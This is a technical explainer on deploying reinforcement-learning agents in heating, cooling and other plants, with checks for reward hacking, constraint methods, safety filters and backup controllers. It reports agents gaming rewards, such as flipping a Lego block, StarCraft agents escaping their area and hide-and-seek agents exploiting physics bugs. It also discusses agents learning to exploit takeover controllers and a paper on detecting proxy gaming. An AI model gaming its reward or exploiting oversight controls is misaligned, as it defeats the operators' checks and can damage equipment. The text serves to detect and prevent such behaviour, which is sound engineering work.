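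### What a reward curve leaves out

A reward curve plots the total reward an agent earns during training, but it doesn't show how the agent earned it. On the Darmstadt heating network, Lademann and colleagues report a total of −1,345 for the agent over 90 simulated days and −1,839 for the existing rules, so the agent was clearly better if judged by total reward alone.

An engineer who knew the network would also notice that the agent was not using the heat storage to take advantage of electricity prices. The engineer would know that the manufacturer of the gas-fired units specifies an average running time of at least three hours per start, so the agent's simulated average of 4.4 hours was acceptable. They would recognize that a tank that reads colder at the top than at the bottom probably has a faulty sensor, because hot water rises. They would also know which habits the operators would put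 up with.

### A sequence of checks

Engineers can examine a suspicious policy in roughly the order below. Only the last check requires letting the agent control the plant.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log each part of the reward, and the plant's own measures, separately | One objective sacrificed for another | Anything nobody measures |
| Compare with the existing controller | Unusual ways of running the plant | Faults that both controllers share |
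| Look for actuators at their limits or switching rapidly | Missing costs for wear or effort | Harm from moderate, steady commands |
| Test mass and energy balances | Simulator bugs and faulty sensors | Harm that obeys the laws of physics |
| Replay the policy in a different or finer simulator | Reliance on one simulator's errors | Omissions common to both simulators |
| Run short, supervised trials | Differences between model and plant | Slow damage and rare events |

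Separate logs can reveal problems that don't show up in the total reward. In the Darmstadt simulation, the total reward improved even though the gas-fired units ran for much shorter periods, which only a separate record of running times shows. On the real network, the agent's total was −297, compared with −95 for rule-based control, and the separate measures show that most of the loss came from water that was too cold.

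It also helps to log measures that are not in the reward, such as energy efficiency in Darmstadt. The agent raised it from 69.7 to 72.1 percent in simulation, but on the real network the agent reached 72.4 percent, while the rules reached 74.7 percent.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compares an agent for an industrial compressed-air system with the controller installed in the real system. The measures are total reward, distance from setpoints and how often each breaks a constraint.

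Such a comparison has to be fair. Lademann and colleagues could start both controllers from the same state in simulation but not on the real network, where a controller that starts with a full heat store can use heat it didn't produce. They therefore also report measures such as cost per kilowatt-hour, which are easier to compare than total rewards. A difference from the old controller is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which controller is better. The automatic comparisons that Pan and colleagues tried were unreliable.

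When an actuator settles in the middle of its range, increasing it slightly would usually lose as much reward as it gained. When it stays at one end of its range, the agent would probably have pushed it further if it could. The limit is then restraining the agent where the reward perhaps should have, and an engineer should ask whether whoever set the limit intended this. Sometimes they did. In Gu's version of the Industrial Benchmark, keeping one control at its minimum was a good solution.

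Rapid switching is easy to count in a log, but engineers can also look for it before a trial. The compressed-air researchers vary artificial plant states and watch where the policy turns a compressor on or off. As an invented example, suppose the policy starts a compressor when the pressure falls below 6.80 bar and stops it above 6.85 bar. If the pressure normally fluctuates by 0.1 bar, the compressor will switch constantly.

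**Mass and energy balances.** Suppose a chiller cools 50 kilograms of water per second by 6°C. Each kilogram gives up 4.19 kilojoules per degree, so the chiller removes

50 × 4.19 × 6 ≈ 1,257 kilowatts

of heat. If its compressor draws 200 kilowatts, about 1,457 kilowatts must come out on the other side. Readings there that add up to only 1,200 point to a faulty sensor or a faulty simulator.

Physics also limits how little electricity the chiller can use. The heat it removes per unit of electricity can be at most

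T_cold / (T_hot − T_cold),

with temperatures in kelvin. If the refrigerant absorbs heat at 7°C (280 K) and releases it at 30°C (303 K), the limit is about 12.2, and the compressor needs at least 103 kilowatts. An agent that does the same cooling with 60 kilowatts in a simulator has found a bug.

Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. Over two days, the calibrated Darmstadt simulator was off by 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. Several of its fitted parameters were at the edges of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign that errors remain in the model or the measurements. The agent's simulated efficiency gain was only about 3 percent in relative terms, smaller than either error. Errors that affected the agent and the baseline controller equally would cancel out, but a gain that small deserves suspicion.

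Experts can check a policy by running it in a second simulator. When a policy scores best out of many, part of its score usually comes from errors in the simulator used to select it. A second simulator with unrelated errors won't systematically favour the same policy, so its score is a fairer estimate. But if neither simulator includes wear, neither score will show that a policy wears out the plant.

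A finer-grained simulator can show what happens between the agent's decisions. The Darmstadt agent acted every three minutes, which kept simulation fast, but nobody analysed whether that interval was short enough to capture everything relevant.

In supervised trials in Darmstadt, the agent's commands replaced the control rules, while the local controls for pumps and valves kept working. If the temperature in the buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the rules took over until it was back in range. The log of such a trial should record whether the agent or the rules were in control at each moment, so that the agent doesn't get credit for corrections the rules made.

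Only one gas-fired unit was in use, and it averaged 10.8 hours per start, so the three-day trial can have included only six or seven runs. Those runs show that the water was too cold, but they are too few to reveal much about wear.

### Can software detect reward hacking?

Replaying a policy under changed conditions can be automated. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes controlled changes that should not affect the score of an agent that is really doing the task. If a high score depends on a bug in the simulated physics, for example, altering that detail should lower the score. A separate audit checks that the change has not altered the task itself.

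Experts labelled 2,156 episodes, or complete runs, from 15 environments and five learning algorithms, and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them. The detection method had a precision of 78.4 percent, so about one in five of its alarms was false. Its recall was 81.7 percent, so it missed nearly one in five hacks.

A larger share of the method's alarms would be false on a plant where hacking is rare. In 1,000 episodes with the rate of hacking the experts found, the method would catch 174 of 213 hacks and raise 48 false alarms among the 787 clean episodes, a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 episodes contained hacking, the same rates would give 8 correct alarms and about 60 false ones. Engineers might soon stop checking the alarms if seven in eight were false.

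The paper's first version, from July 2025, covered only RL and combined six specialised detectors. The current version, from January 2026, has a new title and presents the stress test instead. It also adds 1,200 labelled examples from language models, on which precision was 74.2 percent and recall 78.6 percent.

The precision and recall for RL are nevertheless identical in both versions, as is the 54.6 percent reduction in hacking from the proposed countermeasures. Two different methods are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point, so the figures in the current version may describe the original detectors.

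None of the evidence comes from an industrial plant. The RL environments include Atari games and simulated robots, and the three applications in the paper's first version (a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot) were also simulated. In that version, Shihab and colleagues warned that the method could perform worse on production systems and that it needs a well-defined true objective. They also used the detectors to label another 13,091 episodes, but excluded these from the main results because testing the detectors against their own labels would have been circular.

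The current version adds that engineers have to redesign the changes for each new domain. For a plant, someone must know which details a sound policy should be able to ignore. A chiller policy should still work after a small change in how the simulator models pipe friction, but nobody should expect it to work if the chiller's capacity is halved.

### Why Go players could trust Move 37

Strange behaviour can be a useful discovery. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote DeepMind's David Silver, who was there and recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in London, remembers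 an hour or two of uncertainty about what the program was planning. AlphaGo won the game, and such moves are now an accepted part of Go.

Krakovna and colleagues contrast Move 37 with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face after the arm let go. The agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it, which put the bottom face on top. In both cases the agent found an unexpected way to earn reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether such a solution is desirable or counts as gaming depends on whether the task's specification is right. By specification they mean the whole set-up of the task, including the training environment.

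Experts could eventually trust Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning completely. A player might find the move ugly, but could not object that it had caused damage the score left out. An industrial plant has no complete definition of success, so even when a solution does well on every listed objective, the list may omit something important.

The argument also implies that a policy's strangeness alone is weak evidence of whether it is a harmful exploit or a useful discovery. A surprised engineer should ask what the specification lacks, instead of how far the policy differs from usual practice.

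### A safety margin without a price

That advice is harder to follow when a policy meets every written goal. Suppose the temperature in a server room must not exceed 27°C. The old controller keeps it at 24°C, while a new agent keeps it at 26.5°C and saves $20,000 a year. If a chiller fails, the room warms by half a degree per minute, and the standby chiller takes four minutes to start. (All the numbers are invented.)

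Under the old controller, the room would take six minutes to reach the limit, so the standby chiller would start in time. Under the agent it would take one minute, and the room would overheat. If each overheating costs $100,000, the result depends on how often chillers fail:

| Chiller failures | Saving per year | Expected damage per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 years | $20,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
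| One in 5 years | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| One in 10 years | $20,000 | $10,000 | +$10,000 |

Whether a policy is a harmful exploit or a useful discovery depends on how often failures occur. The owner probably could not determine this from a three-month trial. If failures occurred once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in three months would be about 88 percent.

Krakovna and colleagues could reply that the specification was wrong if it ignored frequent failures. That is correct, but somebody has to think of chiller failures to notice the error. Their argument defines the difference between ingenuity and gaming well, but it doesn't provide a test for telling them apart.

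An engineer can ask what a margin is for before letting an agent use it. The three degrees in this example give the standby chiller time to take over. Other margins may no longer be needed, perhaps because they compensated for a sensor that somebody has since replaced. In the live cooling trials, the engineers were glad to see the agent run a supply pipe at exactly its temperature limit.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar conflict in Diplomacy, a board game in which players command European powers. Meta's program Diplodocus sometimes played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border open to a French attack. Most opponents did not attack, and the strategy worked very well. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, suspects that experienced players would get better results on average if they copied it. Zijlstra still avoids the full version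 because it could lose a game that was otherwise going well.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that experts may keep a wide safety margin to get consistent results, while RL finds a higher expected reward by operating on that margin. Neither side is wrong about the game. Standard RL maximises average reward, while Zijlstra also wants to avoid bad games. A plant owner usually has even more reason to avoid bad outcomes, since a good average does little to make up for a destroyed turbine.

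### When experts reject sound solutions

Experts can also be too cautious. Poker players usually bet up to about the size of the pot, the money already at stake. The poker program Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. According to Noam Brown, who led its development, top players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who often go all in for no reason. The association was accurate, but it kept experts from seeing that overbets could be very effective with the right mix of hands. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

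In an air traffic control experiment called MUFASA, 16 controllers received computer advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Half of the advice was disguised replays of their own earlier solutions, and the other half was different but workable solutions from colleagues. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues'. But TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, which describes a follow-up project, reports that they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8 percent).

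Controllers may choose different solutions on different days, or they may dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. In either case, rejecting a replay did little harm if the controller had another good solution. A single expert's rejection is therefore weak evidence against an exotic solution. If plant operators behaved the same way, they would turn down about a quarter of proposals that were as good as their own.

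In a later study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and used the data from 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received advice that matched their personal preferences, the group's preferences, or neither. The advice that matched neither came from an RL agent trained to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

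How closely the advice matched air traffic controllers' preferences affected whether they accepted it and how much they agreed with it. Their response to the RL agent's advice depended particularly on how far apart it kept the aircraft, and controllers whose preferred distance was closer to the agent's responded more positively. Those who responded less positively may have been protecting a margin that the agent's objective undervalued, or one that they kept only out of habit, and acceptance ratings can't distinguish the two.

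The effect of familiarity was less clear in *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016). Its nine trainee controllers also accepted advice more often when it matched their own strategy, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

One way to use expert judgement without relying on taste is to ask experts how a solution would cause harm. The physicists on TCV objected that the agent's use of the coils put mechanical strain on the machine, which engineers can calculate or measure. They can't test an objection like "We never run it like that", though it may be the first sign of knowledge that nobody has put into words. It also helps to ask several experts, and to ask them again later without saying where the proposal came from.

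### Can explanations help operators?

An expert who understands why an agent acts strangely should be in a better position to judge it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which comes from the same project as the study by Westin and colleagues, sorts AI systems by how well they match the controller's own strategy and how well they explain themselves:

| | Little explanation | Good explanation |
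|---|---|---|
| Unlike the controller's strategy | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
| Like the controller's strategy | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

Exotic solutions belong in the top row of the table, where a good explanation moves them from "stupid" to "peculiar". But the table describes a system as doing "the right thing" when it matches the controller's strategy, which leaves no place for a strange solution that is better than the controller's. Exploits and discoveries would both count as "peculiar" if they were well explained, so people would still have to tell them apart.

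The compressed-air researchers combine three methods to explain the policy. They probe it with artificial plant states, calculate how much a small change in each input would alter the agent's action, and use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. An engineer can then compare the inputs that influence the agent with those that should. If the decision to start a compressor depends heavily on the time of day and hardly at all on the pressure, the agent has probably learned a daily routine that will fail on an unusual day.

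Studies of whether such explanations help people often recruit participants with no connection to a plant. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an online trial in which 70 people who were not AI experts tried to identify why an agent had failed. *xSRL* (2024) recruited 270 students and online participants to judge agents in a simulated navigation task. These studies can test whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it would help an experienced operator notice that a policy is wearing out a pump.

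The controllers in the study by Westin and colleagues were professionals with 4 to 36 years of experience, which makes the study more relevant. They saw each piece of advice with one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to conflict, or the diagram with a written reason. However, the researchers emphasise their findings about how well the advice matched the controllers' preferences.

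Lademann and colleagues point out that explaining one action at a time may also be too narrow. An operator may understand why the Darmstadt agent charged the heat storage at 10:00 and discharged it at 10:03, and still want to know why it does this all day.

Methods such as SHAP can also only attribute a network's actions to inputs the network receives. The controller on TCV received no measurement of the load on the machine's supports. An explanation of its actions could have shown a physicist which coils it was using, but the physicist would still have had to know how those coils affect the structure.

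## How can knowledge of the plant be built into the agent?

A physicist who knows how the coils load a tokamak can reject a bad policy, but only after the agent has learned it. Engineers can also supply such knowledge in advance, through the agent's inputs, reward or available actions. The live cooling trials used nearly all of these methods, and Luo and colleagues describe what they added and the problems that led them to add it.

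### How the cooling agent chose an action

Every five minutes, the agent in the trials predicted the result of each action on a long list of possible actions and picked one, all within about a minute. It had no network that output actions directly.

The software listed combinations of settings. Each setting had a range, such as 40 to 52°F for the water leaving a chiller, and a minimum step size. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations. The 59 constraints on actions cut these to about 100,000. Because the software applied these constraints before it did anything else with the list, the agent could not break them.

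Ten neural networks then made predictions for every remaining candidate. They predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained sensor readings would reach. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, so their disagreement gave a rough measure of uncertainty. For each upper limit u, a candidate had to satisfy

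μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α sets the amount of caution. The trials used an α of 1. Among the candidates that passed, the agent normally chose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for power.

The table shows three candidates, with invented numbers and a limit of 45°F on the water temperature.

| Candidate | Water temperature (μ + σ) | Power (μ + σ) | Result |
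|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.5 + 0.2 = 44.7°F | 700 + 10 = 710 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.2 + 1.0 = 45.2°F | 640 + 20 = 660 kW | Discarded |
| C | 44.0 + 0.3 = 44.3°F | 680 + 50 = 730 kW | Passes, but scores worse than A |

Candidate B has the lowest predicted power and a predicted temperature below the limit, but the networks' temperature predictions differ too much. Candidate C should use less power than A, though the prediction is less certain. This caution counteracts a search's tendency to pick overrated actions, but only when the networks' predictions differ. Ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and the margin is then too small.

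The agent explored in 5 percent of its decisions, about 14 a day. In those decisions it favoured actions with uncertain results, which it otherwise avoided. This produced more informative data for the next day's training. The exploratory actions had already passed both sets of constraints.

The building's own control system could still change a command before passing it to the equipment. It also took over if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Staff could switch the agent off at any time, and only an operator could switch it back on.

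### What the engineers had to add

The networks ignored the actions partly because they had too many inputs. The plant supplied 176 measurements, and the weather and the building's load alone predict energy use quite well. The engineers kept 50 of the measurements. For each group of predictions, they started with the few actions that directly affect the result and added a handful of other measurements. For instance, a network that predicts water flow needs little more than the flow setpoint and some readings from near the pump.

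This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Luo and colleagues accepted the increase because the networks became better at predicting what an action would change, which is the prediction the agent needs.

The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers wrote separate rules for stopping a chiller. They let the existing system decide the order in which the chillers take turns, because that order affects the plant for weeks.

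The written limits needed checking too. One temperature limit was a formula with nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities, some of which changed over time. In other cases, a sensor used different units from the constants in the constraints. If a sensor reports Celsius, a limit of 45 meant as Fahrenheit would allow water as warm as 113°F.

The savings of about 9 and 13 percent can't be divided among these additions, because the weather and load varied too much, and the trials were too short, to remove one addition at a time and measure the difference. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent has fewer choices when equipment runs near full capacity.

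### Ways to express a limit

The cooling agent checked its limits just before acting, which is only one way to enforce them. The table shows how an engineer could use six tools to keep a chiller from starting too often.

| Tool | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty term | Subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each start | Somebody has to find the right amount |
| Constrained optimisation | Set a maximum number of starts and let training adjust the penalty | The agent may exceed the limit during training or on single days |
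| Hard limit on actions | Allow only one or two chillers to run | Blocks good actions outside the range |
| Action masking | Block the start command for two hours after the last start | Needs a rule that software can check in advance |
| Termination rule | End a training run after too many starts | The agent never learns what lies beyond the limit |
| Safety filter | Let a second program replace unsafe commands | The agent may come to depend on it |

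### The trouble with fixed penalties

Penalties are the easiest tool to add because they change only the reward. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. A facility manager may know that 46°F is too warm without knowing how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to prevent it.

A penalty that is set too low may have no effect. In the earlier chiller example, 19 extra starts a day saved 20 kWh, so rapid cycling remains the better of the two schedules until the penalty exceeds about 1.05 kWh per start, when the agent switches to a single start a day.

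Now suppose the manufacturer allows at most 10 starts a day, and a middle schedule with 10 starts uses 92 kWh. This is the best permitted schedule, because it saves 8 kWh compared with normal running. The table gives the energy plus penalties for each schedule, in kWh, and the agent picks the schedule with the lowest total in each column.

| Schedule | Starts | No penalty | 0.5 per start | 1.0 per start | 1.1 per start |
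|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 | 100 | 100.5 | 101 | 101.1 |
| Middle schedule | 10 | 92 | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Rapid cycling | 20 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 102 |

No penalty makes the agent choose the middle schedule. That schedule scores better than rapid cycling only when the penalty is above 1.2 kWh per start, and better than normal running only when it is below 0.89 kWh.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the same thing for a simple mathematical problem. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin x = ε. But with a penalty of c times sin x in place of the limit, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which reduces sin x further than necessary. The penalty method can find only compromises on the outer, convex edge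 of the set of possible results, and the middle schedule lies inside that edge.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take several training runs. In one example, it took seven complete runs to find a penalty that removed half of a neural network's connections, as intended. At one to three days per run, as on TCV, seven runs would take one to three weeks.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. An engineer who reduces a penalty from 1.1 to 1.0 appears to be tuning the software. Raising a limit on the number of starts from 10 to 20 is an obvious change, and an inspector can check the plant's logs against the limit.

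Their argument against penalties concerns requirements that are not negotiable. A penalty still suits a preference with no clear threshold, such as wanting somewhat less fan noise.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

Constrained optimisation starts from the limit and works out the penalty. The engineer states the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is the expected amount of whatever the engineer wants to limit, and d is the limit. A common method combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian,

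L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[C(π) − d].

Training looks for a policy that makes L large, while it adjusts the multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty. After each round the multiplier changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d]),

where η sets the size of the change. The penalty rises as long as the agent exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. If it never stops rising, the agent probably cannot meet the limit at all, which is useful to know.

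In the chiller example, let d be 10 starts and η be 0.05, and suppose the agent always picks the best schedule for the current penalty. The penalty starts at 0, so the agent cycles rapidly. Each day of rapid cycling has 20 starts and raises the penalty by 0.5, so after three days the penalty is 1.5. The agent then switches to normal running, which lowers the penalty by 0.45 a day until rapid cycling is the best schedule again. The agent keeps alternating, and in the long run it cycles rapidly on 9 days out of every 19.

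The average is exactly 10 starts a day and 90.5 kWh of energy, slightly better than the middle schedule. This is an excellent result if the manufacturer's limit applies to the average, but if it applies to every day, the agent breaks it almost half the time. The standard formulation limits an expected total, so an engineer who needs a limit on each day has to define C differently, for example as the number of days with more than 10 starts.

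*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports similar swings in real training runs, where the multiplier oscillates and overshoots, causing agents to break their limits. The rule above reacts only to the accumulated violation, so it is equivalent to the integral part of a PID controller. Adding the proportional and derivative parts damped the oscillations. *Position* uses a similar correction, which lets the method solve the cosine problem at every limit tested.

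Research on the problem continues. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances. The tests were all in simulation, where an overshoot does no damage. An agent that learns on a real plant would exceed the plant's limits while the multiplier settled.

Self-adjusting penalties are easier to set up than fixed ones. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 values for a fixed penalty and the same 20 values for η. None of the fixed penalties came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the values for η did. With a self-adjusting penalty, the classifier was 84 percent accurate at the target, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge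 that a finer search might have found a good fixed penalty. The experiment involved a classifier and not a controller, so it is weak evidence of how much tuning a plant would need.

### Putting the limits in order

An engineer can also rank the limits instead of choosing a penalty weight for breaking them. In the controller for the Australian campus chillers, only one part of the reward is active at any moment, and energy use ranks last.

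The two hard limits required the cooling supplied to match the buildings' demand and the returning water to stay between 6.56 and 14°C. Over a two-month evaluation, the agent used 66.5 megawatt-hours, 28 percent less than the 92.4 used by the existing rules. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* doesn't describe a live trial, and the result apparently comes from a plant model that assumes no heat loss in the pipes. The figure is therefore not comparable with the savings Luo and colleagues measured.

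A third limit, that no chiller should run below 20 percent of its capacity, was soft, meaning the agent could trade it off against energy use. The agent broke it more often than the old rules did, for short periods when the buildings needed less than 300 kilowatts of cooling. Three of the chillers have a capacity of 1,700 kilowatts each, so the limit for each is 340 kilowatts. The fourth has a capacity of 710 kilowatts and could have carried most of these small loads alone without breaking the limit. But it is less efficient, so the agent may have broken the limit to save energy.

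Ranking prevents such trade-offs between the hard limits and energy only within a single step, because rewards still add up over time. If a violation reduces the reward by 10 now but adds 1 in each of the next 20 steps, the agent gets a higher total reward by breaking the limit.

### Weights from the old controller

The team in Darmstadt used the existing rules to choose weights for everything that had no price: temperature errors, starts, runs shorter than the permitted minimum, and training runs that ended early.

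An old controller can supply such weights because its rules imply prices for certain actions. In a hypothetical example, if operators start a gas-fired unit only when they expect to save at least €2, a penalty of about €2 per start would preserve that judgement. Weights derived this way are easier to defend than guesses, but they carry over any mistakes in the old rules.

In Darmstadt, the borrowed weights did not make the agent as gentle on the equipment as the old controller. In simulation, the agent ran the gas-fired units for an average of only 4.4 hours per start, much less than the old controller did. A separate rule prevented the agent from stopping a unit within three hours of starting it. Since this average was not far above three hours, that rule may have protected the units more than the penalty did.

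### Blocking actions

The three-hour rule is an example of action masking. Before each decision, software sets the probability of every currently disallowed action to zero, and the agent chooses among the rest. A mask would also solve the problem with the middle schedule, because software can count the starts and block the eleventh. No penalty is necessary, and the limit holds every day, including during training.

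In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) measured the effect of masking invalid actions in a simulated recycling plant. One part of the plant sorts waste into five containers, and another empties them into two presses that make bales. An agent controlling the presses has 11 actions: do nothing, or use either press on any container. If one press is busy, five of the 11 actions are invalid. Without a mask, the simulator ignored an invalid action and the agent wasted its turn.

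Without masking, every trained agent finished with a negative total reward, though all did better than choosing actions at random. With masking, the totals became positive, and the size of the action space mattered less. A single agent controlling the whole plant, with 22 actions, did worse than two specialised agents without masking but about as well with it.

A simple set of rules still beat all of them. They adjusted the sorting machine to the most common material on the belt and emptied the fullest container whenever a press was free. Maus and colleagues caution that the rules may suit this simulator unusually well and that the agents trained for only 100,000 steps. They also trained the agents with a single random seed, so another run might have given different results.

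The mask in this experiment removed only actions that had no effect, so it made learning easier without making anything safer or removing a useful option. Blocking actions that the equipment could carry out is a bigger decision, because some of them might be good.

Engineers make a similar decision when they design the action space. In Darmstadt, the two gas-fired units and the boiler could each be off or run at one of two temperatures, and the storage could charge, discharge or stay idle. This gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations instead of a continuous range. The researchers took these options from the existing rules to make operation more stable. Lademann and colleagues warn that such choices, though they speed up learning, "may exclude the true optimal solution".

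### Ending a run early

Masking works when software can determine in advance that an action is forbidden. Often a violation appears only after the action, as when a coil current drifts past its maximum. In simulation, a termination rule can stop the run at that point. The TCV team's simulator calculated five small steps for each controller decision and checked for violations at every step, so a brief violation between two decisions could also end the run.

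A termination rule trains the agent to stay within a limit, but it doesn't enforce the limit on the plant. A network that has learned to stay below a maximum current in simulation may still exceed it in conditions that weren't part of its training.

### Filters and backup controllers

A safety filter checks each command while the plant is running. Some filters hand control to a simpler backup controller when the agent is about to leave a safe region. Others look for the safe command closest to the one the agent proposed.

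The safe region has to be smaller than the region within the limits. In the server-room example, a filter that waited for the 27°C limit would have acted too late to prevent overheating. Engineers can define the safe region in advance, or the filter can repeatedly run a simulation to check whether the backup controller could still prevent a violation.

If an agent trains with a filter, it may never learn to be safe without one. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with different filters and settings and tested them with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence". Filters that switched to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined region interfered least with learning. They also tried to replicate earlier studies of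 safe RL and found that many comparisons were unfair. When they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

The agent's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter is always there. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on robots, uses the same filter in training and in operation. The agent experiences the consequences of being overruled and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. This suggests that plant engineers should log every intervention and either keep the filter permanently or test the agent without it.

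### Fixes that open new loopholes

An agent can learn to exploit its backup controller, as the StarCraft II agents exploited the game's built-in program by leaving their area of control. In the cooling trials, an operator had to restore the agent's control after a takeover, but in Darmstadt control returned automatically. An agent that kept learning on the Darmstadt plant could therefore learn to rely on the backup rules, because a takeover carried no penalty. Penalizing the agent for each takeover would remove that incentive, if the penalty is large enough.

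Dharna and colleagues write that the StarCraft agents first farmed their enemies' regenerating shields and then, once the researchers had fixed that, escaped from the area. The first-hand accounts don't clearly support this order. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, places the escape in "the first experiments", which used no reward shaping, whereas the shield exploit depended on a shaped reward for inflicting damage. The two exploits may therefore have come from different set-ups, and neither account shows that fixing the shield exploit led to the escape.

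The hide-and-seek experiment is better evidence. After the researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it, the agents developed the strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading rooms with boxes. The agents kept searching and later found the box-surfing and ramp bugs. The walls had stopped the hiders from winning by running away, but they did not create those bugs.

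A plant engineer should expect the same pattern. After a penalty stops a chiller from cycling, an agent otherwise rewarded only for low energy use may start to cycle a pump or let the humidity rise. Each new limit means checking everything else again, including measurements that looked fine before.

### When rules remove good solutions

A long list of rules meant to block every loophole in advance would also block useful discoveries. In the cooling trials, the old Sequence of Operations used a fixed target for the temperature of the water coming from the cooling towers. If the engineers had made that target a constraint, the agent could not have saved energy by making the water colder. Applying the supply pipe's 45°F limit to the chillers' setpoints would also have seemed natural, but it would have prevented the agent from compensating for the mismatched sensors.

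Termination rules can also rule out useful solutions. Simulations of walking robots usually end a run when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time, and a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then falls doesn't lose credit for thrashing on the ground. Batra and colleagues (2024), whose work Dharna and colleagues describe, removed the rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The simulated robot fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. Most users would not want such a gait, but it might help a robot with damaged feet.

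This is why Degrave and colleagues advise specifying as little as possible. In their experiment with two plasmas in one vessel, they rewarded the agent for holding each plasma in position while increasing its current, but did not specify their shapes. They say this let the agent adapt the shapes as the current rose. To prescribe the shapes, a physicist would have had to know in advance which ones would remain stable.

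The same project had to restrict how its agents used the coils, so even a minimal specification must include the machine's limits. Minimal specification is more workable if engineers limit the result wherever they can measure it and leave the method open. Limiting the load on a support, for example, would allow every harmless combination of coils, whereas banning certain combinations would also rule out some harmless ones. But a load limit requires a sensor or a model of the structure. Without either, restricting the method is safer, and recording the reason helps somebody lift the restriction later.

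Needless restrictions are hard to find because they trigger no alarms. Comparing the agent with the old controller, as the engineers did in the cooling trials, can reveal only restrictions that the old controller would have broken. If neither the old controller nor the agent has tried an action that a rule blocks, the logs contain no evidence of how much performance is lost by blocking it.
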